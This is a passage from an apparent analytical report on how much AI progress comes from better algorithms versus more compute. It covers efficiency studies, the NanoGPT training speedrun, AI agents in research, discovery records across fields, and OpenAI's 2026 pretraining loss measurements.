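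Effective compute measures both kinds of gain on one scale. It is the compute that the old methods would have needed to match the new model, calculated by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and 3 × 10^25 the next, and its new methods need a quarter as much compute as the old ones for the same performance. The second model's effective compute is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, twelve times the first model's, with a factor of three from compute and a factor of four from methods. Since the factors multiply, researchers compare them by counting doublings. Compute contributed about 1.6 doublings and methods 2, so methods account for about 56% of the gain.

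The laboratory knows the factor of three from its own records, but somebody has to estimate the factor of four.

### Retraining old models, or fitting a curve

The most direct way to separate the gain from ideas from the gain from compute is to train old and new designs to the same standard and count the operations each needs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. The best design from 2019 matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. Efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while Moore's law would have made chips 11 times better over those seven years.

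Small choices affect such results substantially. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls the size of the adjustments to a network's weights, which alone often raised the measured efficiency of newer designs two- to fourfold.

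Retraining hundreds of language models would cost far too much, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted an equation to published results instead. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it has read, and added time:

loss = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training text and t is the year of publication. A, B, α and β are constants. g and h are the rates at which each weight and each token count for more in later models, and together they give the rate of algorithmic progress.

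They tried about 90 versions of this equation on some 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given loss halved roughly every eight months, with a range of 2 to 22 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, or about 14 doublings. Training compute grew about a millionfold over those years, or 20 doublings, so compute contributed more. But no pair of models in the data showed a gain near 22,000-fold, and the researchers warned against taking the extrapolation literally.

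Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a combined benchmark score, using the method behind Epoch AI's index. Their equation is simpler:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because models in the same generation used the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

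The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models. The first two LLaMA generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold. The researchers distrust the last figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

If the sixfold estimate is right, methods and compute have contributed about equally. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year on this scale, and better methods would have produced about 0.3 units of that with no extra compute.

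*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, gives a higher estimate. It looks only at whichever model reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

| Estimate | Standard held fixed | Years | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
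| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | Combined benchmark score | up to 2025 | 6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, models with the best methods | Combined benchmark score | up to 2025 | 9-fold |
| MIRI | Benchmark score, cheapest model to reach it | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Each row measures something different, so the last column does not by itself show an acceleration. The benchmark estimates include gains from reinforcement learning, which the loss estimate leaves out. Developers who are catching up can also copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, and the 2025 study excluded models trained on such answers.

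### Inventions that pay off only in large models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to specific inventions by taking a small modern transformer and replacing its components with older versions, one at a time. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements must overlap.

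They then added other people's estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs. That brought the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small.

Varying the amount of compute revealed much of the missing gain. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending both trends to 2023 compute budgets gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A second invention, a better rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more text, also mattered more at larger scales. The rule published in 2020 by a team that included Jared Kaplan gave too little to text. The corrected rule of 2022, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, was worth another 3.7-fold gain by 2023.

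Including the 2.6-fold gain from the other known sources, the explained total is about 3,360-fold, and those two inventions account for 88% of the doublings in it. The remaining factor of 6.5 is unexplained and might come from better data or from many small improvements that nobody has tested.

Some inventions help more in large models because they remove a problem that small models don't have. One example in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* is multi-query attention, which saves memory. It does little for a small model, but memory becomes a serious constraint as models grow. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, has helped models of every size. Other methods, such as the new optimisers described earlier, help less in larger models.

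Any single yearly rate of algorithmic progress is misleading because it depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if nobody invented anything new and laboratories trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer with a bigger budget every year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by 63% a year at the usual rate of spending growth. A 100-fold advantage would become 163-fold after one year. The same model would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the measured rate of progress on that comparison would be zero.

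It also means there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between ideas and compute. Suppose a new method multiplies effective compute by 4 at a budget of 10^20 operations and by 64 at 10^24. A laboratory that adopts the method while increasing its budget from 10^20 to 10^24 raises its effective compute 640,000-fold. The idea gets credit for a factor of 4, or about 10% of the doublings, if we count the method first, and for a factor of 64, or about 31%, if we count the budget increase first.

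The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million weights. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so large LSTMs might perform better with better tuning. Gundlach and colleagues changed the estimated difference between the trends by 25% in either direction, and the two big inventions still supplied most of the gain. Their study stops in 2023, so it doesn't show how much recent inventions depend on scale.

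### A comparison with last year's methods

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research group Forethought, thinks this problem matters less for the laboratories' own figures. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he examines whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research without more chips. If past efficiency gains depended on growing budgets, they are a poor guide to what would happen if budgets stopped growing.

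Davidson accepts that argument but guesses that companies compare their methods with the previous year's, not with an LSTM. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It extrapolates the trend for its 2025 methods and estimates that they would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives a gain of about 3.3-fold.

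Part of that gain comes from the extra compute. To exclude that part, the company could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the smaller model, the gain with compute held constant is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models, whereas it grew by a factor of thousands between the first transformers and the models of 2023.

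Davidson invented the numbers, but Gundlach's results suggest a correction of about that size. If an advantage grows by 63% when compute grows about fourfold, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 when compute triples. A company would then overstate its yearly gain by about half if all its new methods depended on scale as strongly as the transformer did. It is still unclear whether companies measure progress this way. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains and guesses that they come from a calculation like his first one, and he asks companies to publish the second.

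### Better text or better models

None of these estimates cleanly separates the effect of better models from that of better training text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested the two separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they collected one openly published training recipe (the network's design, the optimiser and various settings) and one public dataset. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data.

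The study compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. It couldn't use loss, because a model does better on text that resembles its own training data. With 10^19 operations, six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a new recipe helped even without new data.

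The datasets changed a great deal between 2019 and 2025. The 2019 dataset contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were starting from copies of nearly the whole web and training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han think model research mattered mainly because it made large training runs possible at all. As models and clusters of chips grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Fixing these problems lets a laboratory use a hundred times more compute, but may not save any compute in a small model that never had them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar point about engineers who keep ever larger clusters running at the same percentage of their theoretical speed. To outsiders, their company seems to have made no algorithmic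 progress and only bought more compute.

Data quality may also matter less in big models. A small model has limited capacity, and poor pages use up some that good pages could have used. A large model can learn from huge amounts of mediocre text. If its developers filter too strictly, they have to train it on the same pages dozens of times, which tends to work worse than using more text of lower average quality.

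Both arguments are plausible, but an experiment at 10^19 operations can't test them. Because the experiment starts in 2019, when the transformer was already in use, it also leaves out the invention that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable. It covers only published recipes, and laboratories may have kept better ones to themselves.

Gains from data are also hard to separate from gains from ideas, because better data often comes from better ideas. Training a program to pick useful web pages is as much an invention as a new optimiser. Patel and Han found a gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, from data and recipes together, and 1.24-fold a year from recipes alone. The second figure could support the view that ideas are drying up, but only if most work on data doesn't count as research.

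Improving training text may also have a limit, since researchers can't keep improving the same web text forever. Laboratories now also train on synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models, but Patel and Han did not test how well this works. If it works poorly, they expect the main source of pretraining gains to stall, although they say they have no particular reason to think it will.

### Fewer operations than outsiders thought

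In December 2026, Kaplan attributed much more of the gain to algorithms. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He thought a company might be able to stay at the leading edge without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single model.

Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said on the same day that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company used. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the field, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that many recent gains came from better algorithms. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning.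 A reply adds that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

Anthropic is in a position to know, and McCandlish admitted that publishing the figure put the company at a competitive disadvantage. But the company was also arguing that laws in California and New York should lower their threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. That change would bring more of its own models under the rules, so the argument doesn't look like simple self-interest. A bigger problem is that Anthropic hasn't said how much compute each model used, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many doublings came from algorithms.

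Kaplan's statement conflicts less with the earlier estimates than it appears to. The study that attributed the larger share of the gain to compute ended in 2023 and measured only how well models predicted text. Kaplan was writing about recent years and about capability after all training. He was also describing one company, which believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals do.

He added that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories use enormous amounts of it to run experiments and produce synthetic data. Counting only the operations used to train the final model leaves out the experiments that led to its design. A laboratory could use ten times as much compute on experiments, find a method that halves the compute needed for training, and record the result entirely as algorithmic progress.

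METR credited AI with about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI's share is below half once growth in compute is counted. He argues that a company whose researchers suddenly had far more ideas to test would also buy more compute to test them. He uses Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute, under which tripling the compute for experiments makes research about 1.6 times as fast with the same amount of labour. The exact share is uncertain because he infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives. The general point still applies to Kaplan's statement, since compute made possible some of the progress that Kaplan credits to algorithms.

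### Whether ideas are drying up

If useful ideas were running out, efficiency should be improving more slowly than it used to. In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues found no sign of such a slowdown up to 2023. They compared progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Efficiency improved faster after each date, though usually only slightly, and the data were too noisy for them to detect a small change.

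They found that algorithms accounted for a shrinking share of the gains. That alone is not evidence that ideas were getting scarcer, because the share also shrinks when compute grows faster. For example, if methods become three times as efficient every year while the growth of compute rises from twofold to fivefold a year, the share due to methods falls from 61% to 41%, even though methods are improving as fast as before.

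Rapid measured progress is equally weak evidence that researchers keep finding new ideas. After 2017, laboratories could record efficiency gains for years just by training larger transformers. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a few large inventions, years apart, produced most of the progress, with many small ones in between. If so, several years of small improvements would be normal.

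A large gain from a new idea may have arrived since their study ended. They cite an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is more than Chinchilla scaling was worth by 2023. The comparison favors reasoning models because they cost more to run. Still, a gain of that size in 2024 is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field had already used up its good ideas.

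If the supply of chips stopped growing, it would be harder to separate the contribution of ideas from that of compute. Efficiency gains that depend on scale would shrink, even if researchers were as inventive as ever. Researchers would also find it harder to identify another advance as important as the transformer, because a method that helps only in very large models can look useless in a small test.

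## What record times on fixed problems show about the supply of ideas

Organisers of small tests can hold compute constant, which is an advantage over comparisons of commercial models. In a speedrun, contestants train a model to a fixed target on fixed hardware, and the shortest training time wins, so a bigger training budget can't explain a new record. Contestants also publish their code, so others can rerun a record and see which change produced it.

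The best-documented of these contests is the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024. Contestants train a language model with about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. They may change the model's design, the optimiser and the software that runs on the chips. The chips and the training text stay the same, so a new record can't come from faster hardware or better data.

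### Where a 31-fold gain came from

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In April, a METR researcher reviewed the code behind every record with an AI agent's help and judged how hard each idea was to think of and where it came from.

Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas they borrowed but changed substantially contributed another factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented for the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. These factors multiply, so the two kinds of borrowed ideas together account for about a 20-fold speedup, compared with 31-fold overall.

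Most of the gain also came from fairly obvious ideas. METR attributes a factor of 21 to ideas it rated shallow or moderate, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deeper ones. One contestant got a 30% speed-up mainly by switching to a newly released software tool called FlexAttention. The best-known invention, an optimiser called Muon, came as early as the third record. Developers have since used it to train far larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

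Inventions became more common as the contest went on, the opposite of what we would expect if contestants had been running out of ideas. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the records after January 2025 were inventions. Record 58 introduced a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to each other, and METR found no clear precedent for it.

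Good ideas may still have become scarcer. Contestants invented more once they had less published research left to borrow from, but all their inventions together, including Muon, less than doubled the speed. Later improvements were individually small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025, and the most valuable saved only about four seconds.

### Sixteen hours of work for each 1%

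The contest also offers a rare chance to see whether each improvement takes more work than the last. METR based its figure of 16 hours partly on interviews with two contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on those six for a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR used an AI model to estimate the work behind all the other records from their code. The model's estimates were too low for the six records that METR could check, so METR raised all the estimates by 58%. The result was about 1,650 hours of work in two years.

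The work needed to cut the record time by 1% rose sharply once, in January 2025. Before then, it took little more than an hour, because contestants were mostly copying methods that other people had already spent time inventing. Afterward, it took about 16 hours, a twelvefold increase. Original ideas took roughly eight times as much work per 1% as copied ones.

The cost then stayed level while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, β would be close to zero, meaning that ideas were not getting harder to find. METR was surprised by this and doubts it would hold over a wider range.

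Six recollections and an AI model's guesses are too rough to rule out a modest increase in the hours needed for each 1% gain. If β were 0.48, as Erdil and colleagues found for computer chess, a 1% gain would take about 22 hours after the training time had halved, up from 16. The data also leave out general thinking and discussion, which one contributor estimated at about 500 hours over a year.

The choice of unit matters here as much as it did for corn. A 1% gain saves 1.8 seconds when training takes three minutes and 0.9 seconds when it takes one and a half. At a constant 16 hours for each 1% gain, the number of hours needed to save one second therefore doubled.

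The two contributors' accounts suggest that their tools and intuition improved with practice but fewer good ideas were left, and that these effects cancelled out. Both contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

By October 2026 the record was down to 39.9 seconds, and Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026) reported cutting it to 6.7 seconds, a much larger drop than the earlier trend had suggested. An n-gram is a short run of consecutive tokens. Long before today's language models, programs predicted text by counting which token usually followed each n-gram. Brunborg's method looks up n-grams and gives the model hints based on them.

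At 16 hours for each 1%, a sixfold speed-up would have taken about 2,800 hours, more than the estimated total for the contest's first two years. No record between January 2025 and April 2026 had cut the time by more than 8%. The steady number of hours per small gain was therefore a poor guide to what contestants could still find. The trick may help less outside the contest, though. A model that trains for only a few seconds has little time to learn common phrases, so looking them up probably helps it more than it would help a model trained on trillions of tokens.

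### Agents that recombine what people publish

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of them deep, but most recent human records weren't deep either. One agent found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. The teams didn't say how much computing power their agents used, and nobody knows how many attempts failed.

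In June 2026 a system from Recursive lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. The METR test behind the expenditure horizon started from a record set in March. Claude Opus 4.8 improved that time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. The contest's maintainer praised a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.

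The AI company Prime Intellect ran larger experiments on another track of the contest, where contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings. The winning entry is the one that reaches the target in the fewest training steps, however long they take. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

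The agents succeeded by tuning and combining methods that people had published. Claude found one of the best methods, a variant of Muon, only because the staff had restarted it and it checked the contest's website again. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the starting point.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs that Prime Intellect carried out in August, using 18 models with internet access cut off. The runs started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, when the best human entry needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Two runs of the same model could differ by 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the gap, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far too big to be luck.

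Nearly all the models produced similar ideas. The stronger ones repeated experiments with borderline results and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Again, none of them produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect can't tell whether that reflects a limit of the models or the design of the contest.

Most of the human gains also came from borrowed ideas, so an agent that only recombines known methods could still have found much of the 31-fold speed-up. But it would depend on people or other agents to keep inventing methods to combine.

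### What a small contest leaves out

METR gives four reasons to be cautious about using the speedrun as evidence about AI research. The winning ideas may have appeared in the models' training data. The public record includes only the ideas that worked. Methods that help a model with 124 million weights may not help one a thousand times larger. And pretraining is only one part of AI research, so nobody knows how much the rest would speed up if pretraining research progressed faster.

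Gundlach reports in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the contest's methods help a model with 1.5 billion weights nearly as much as they help the contest's small model. The larger model is still tiny compared with those of leading laboratories, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks probably won't scale. The contest may also miss inventions that help mainly in large models, and none of its winning changes is clearly of that kind.

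The contest's pace is also misleading. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. But the contestants started from a design close to 2019's GPT-2 and spent the first months adding improvements that everyone else already used. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year.

Contestants also face different constraints from researchers at leading laboratories. The two contributors METR interviewed had each used only $3,000 to $4,000 of computing time, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Laboratory researchers compete for computing power to test their ideas, and a single test can be very expensive. The contest therefore shows how quickly people can find improvements when experiments are cheap.

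The contest may eventually stop measuring ideas about learning, because as training gets shorter, loading the data and starting the chips' software take up a larger share of the time. Gundlach suggests counting operations instead of time, and expects contests with such tight rules to reach a limit at some point.

### Software flaws, theorems and faster programs

In August 2026, METR checked whether discovery had sped up in many fields, especially after January 2026. It used public records of security flaws, solutions to mathematical problems and improvements to algorithms. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

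| Record | Before | Latest figure in METR's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by late June 2026 |
| Flaws found in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by early August 2026 |
| Flaws found in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by early August 2026 |
| Speed-up in each Gurobi release | 13%, 8.6% and 13.1% in 2022–2024 | 0.6% in 2025 |
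| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 Elo points a year | no sign of acceleration |
| Exponent for matrix multiplication | fell 0.43 between 1969 and 1990 | fell 0.0024 after 2010 |

The rise in reported security flaws is the clearest acceleration, although the totals exaggerate its importance. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were low severity. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of newly reported flaws grew 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have used grew only 10%. Attacks can come months after a flaw becomes public, so the second figure may still rise.

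Paper counts are a poor guide to progress in mathematics, so METR used lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. In 2026, AI helped settle all or part of three entries. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems. It turned out to be false in three or more dimensions. Most of these lists are so short that a few solutions prove little, and METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

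The optimisation records showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish gained about 675 Elo points between 2013 and 2026, or about 50 a year. At that rate, each version should score about 57% against the one from a year earlier. Only one accepted change credited a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial program that solves scheduling and planning problems, became about 1.4 times as fast over four yearly releases. In earlier decades, some programs of this type had roughly doubled in speed every year.

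In a similar speedrun, contestants compete to train a network fastest on one chip to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The company Hiverge used an AI system to cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which was not an unusually large step for that contest.

Matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time, shows the steepest decline. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school, and mathematicians have looked for methods with a lower exponent. If we ignore constant factors, the progress from 1969 to 1990 would cut the number of steps for tables with 10,000 rows by a factor of about 53. The six improvements after 2010 would cut it by only about another 2%.

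Mathematicians haven't proved that the record for matrix multiplication is close to the best possible. The exponent in its running time can't go below 2, because just writing down the answer takes n² steps, but the record is still 2.371. People may have exhausted only one family of methods. The records for Gurobi and matrix multiplication also don't include how much effort went into them, so they show that progress has slowed but not how much of the slowdown comes from ideas getting harder to find.

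### Why optimisation might have lagged

METR suggests several explanations for the differences between fields. People may have spent more on using AI to find security flaws than on AI work in other fields. In April, for example, Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of access to its Mythos model for finding and fixing such flaws. Current models may also be better suited to some problems than to others, and the records in some fields may be too poor to show an acceleration.

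The remaining explanation is that laboratories keep much of their best work private, whereas people who find a security flaw usually have to tell someone before anyone can fix it. Companies do announce some discoveries. OpenAI, for instance, reported that improvements made with its GPT-5.6 Sol model had raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

Secrecy could explain a lack of visible progress in language model training. It is a weak explanation for a lack of progress on Stockfish, which volunteers develop in public, or on the matrix multiplication exponent, where the methods behind recent records are far too slow for practical use, so there is little reason to hide them. Lack of spending seems a more plausible explanation in those two cases. It is also harder to improve a program that thousands of people have already tuned than to find one more flaw in millions of lines of code.

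### Old methods and new theorems after August

The records changed quickly after METR's survey. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, it released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes solution (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

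That month *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two basic assumptions of theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had produced only slight improvements, so researchers had assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. They had made a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points, where the textbook method takes about n³ steps. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

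These gains would look negligible in a speedrun. Even with a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. But researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard, by proving that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for 3SUM or shortest routes. The same kind of link now gives faster methods for a long list of problems. So the size of an improvement can be a very poor measure of what people learned from it.

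Claude found the key algorithm by adapting ideas that had been in print for more than forty years. The problem reduces to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are needed. Ordinary fast methods compute every entry. Claude started from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an algebraic identity found by Arnold Schönhage, and left out the operations needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this approach with other identities, including a better-known set from 1990, and failed.

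This weakens the idea that a long run of tiny improvements means little is left to find in a field. It also makes the agents' tendency to recombine known methods look more valuable than it did in the NanoGPT contest, because there are far more combinations of published ideas than people have had time to test.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Anthropic had announced that Claude, when asked to attack the hypothesis, had failed but had proved something new about a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported at the time that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

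The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites a number theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. The proof took months of expert-guided work, unlike most of OpenAI's 377 results.

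Few people can master fifty years of number theory, so the proof suggests that AI can ease what Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. But AI has also added an enormous amount of research effort, so these results don't show that discoveries now take less effort.

Some people go further and predict that AI will soon run out of open problems. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, whom METR quotes as an extreme view, expected that by the end of 2026 AI would settle about 99% of the questions then open. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams list a standard problem that their method doesn't help with: deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula.

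Machine learning may also benefit less than mathematics from this kind of search, because no program can check a new training method the way Lean checks a proof. Lean's users confirmed the longest proof yet written in it in only a day. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that mathematicians now use Lean to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation of it.

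## The fall in pretraining loss during 2026 and its competing explanations

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, predict text. The earliest is GPT-3.5, from 2022. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training text.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short news summary from overfeed.news, gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76 (47%), started producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further large gains in ability between losses of 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability reaches about 50%.

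Most of the improvement came late. Don't Worry About the Vase reads the chart as showing that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was hardly better than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and was lower still for an unreleased model.

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast. METR now puts the ratio at between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

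GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, is an exception to the long plateau. Its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so part of the 2026 fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached fourteen months earlier.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

A scaling law relates loss to effective compute, C:

loss = E + k / C^α

E is a floor that no model can get below, because some text is unpredictable. For example, a programmer might call a variable "total" or "sum", and nothing earlier in the file determines which. The constants k and α describe how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks.

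Suppose the removable part of the loss is 0.40, and a laboratory's growing compute budget removes a fifth of what remains each year. The loss falls by 0.080 in the first year, 0.064 in the second and 0.051 in the third, even though compute grows by the same factor each year. For the loss to fall seven times as fast as before, effective compute would have to double at least seven times as often, or a new method would have to change how loss depends on compute.

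That makes the 2026 fall sound extraordinary, but the total fall since GPT-4 is not. With a plausible α of 0.15, the formula gives the increase in effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76.

| Assumed floor (E) | Increase in effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5-fold |
| 0.4 | 10-fold |
| 0.6 | 80-fold |

If OpenAI's training compute had grown fourfold a year, a common estimate for leading models, it would have risen about 128-fold in the three and a half years after GPT-4. So ordinary scaling could have produced the whole improvement without better methods. The timing still needs explaining, because so little of the improvement came before 2026 and so much of it came within a few months.

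### Doubts about the chart

OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens. If a new method splits the same text into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 0.947 per token. The change could have hidden some progress in the early years, making the first line too flat and the later acceleration too large. It can't account for the fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 unless OpenAI changed its method again.

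The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that the sample is small. Ord also points out that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code may make them look better than they are. Ivanov measured the loss of open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, and found that the three results were strongly correlated. This somewhat eases the concern about testing on code, but Ivanov used neither OpenAI's sample nor the models on its chart.

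### Two years of research released together

On LessWrong, gw argues that public information explains the timing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once its engineers solved that problem, they could apply all the methods they had found in the meantime and then use the larger budgets that had been out of reach.

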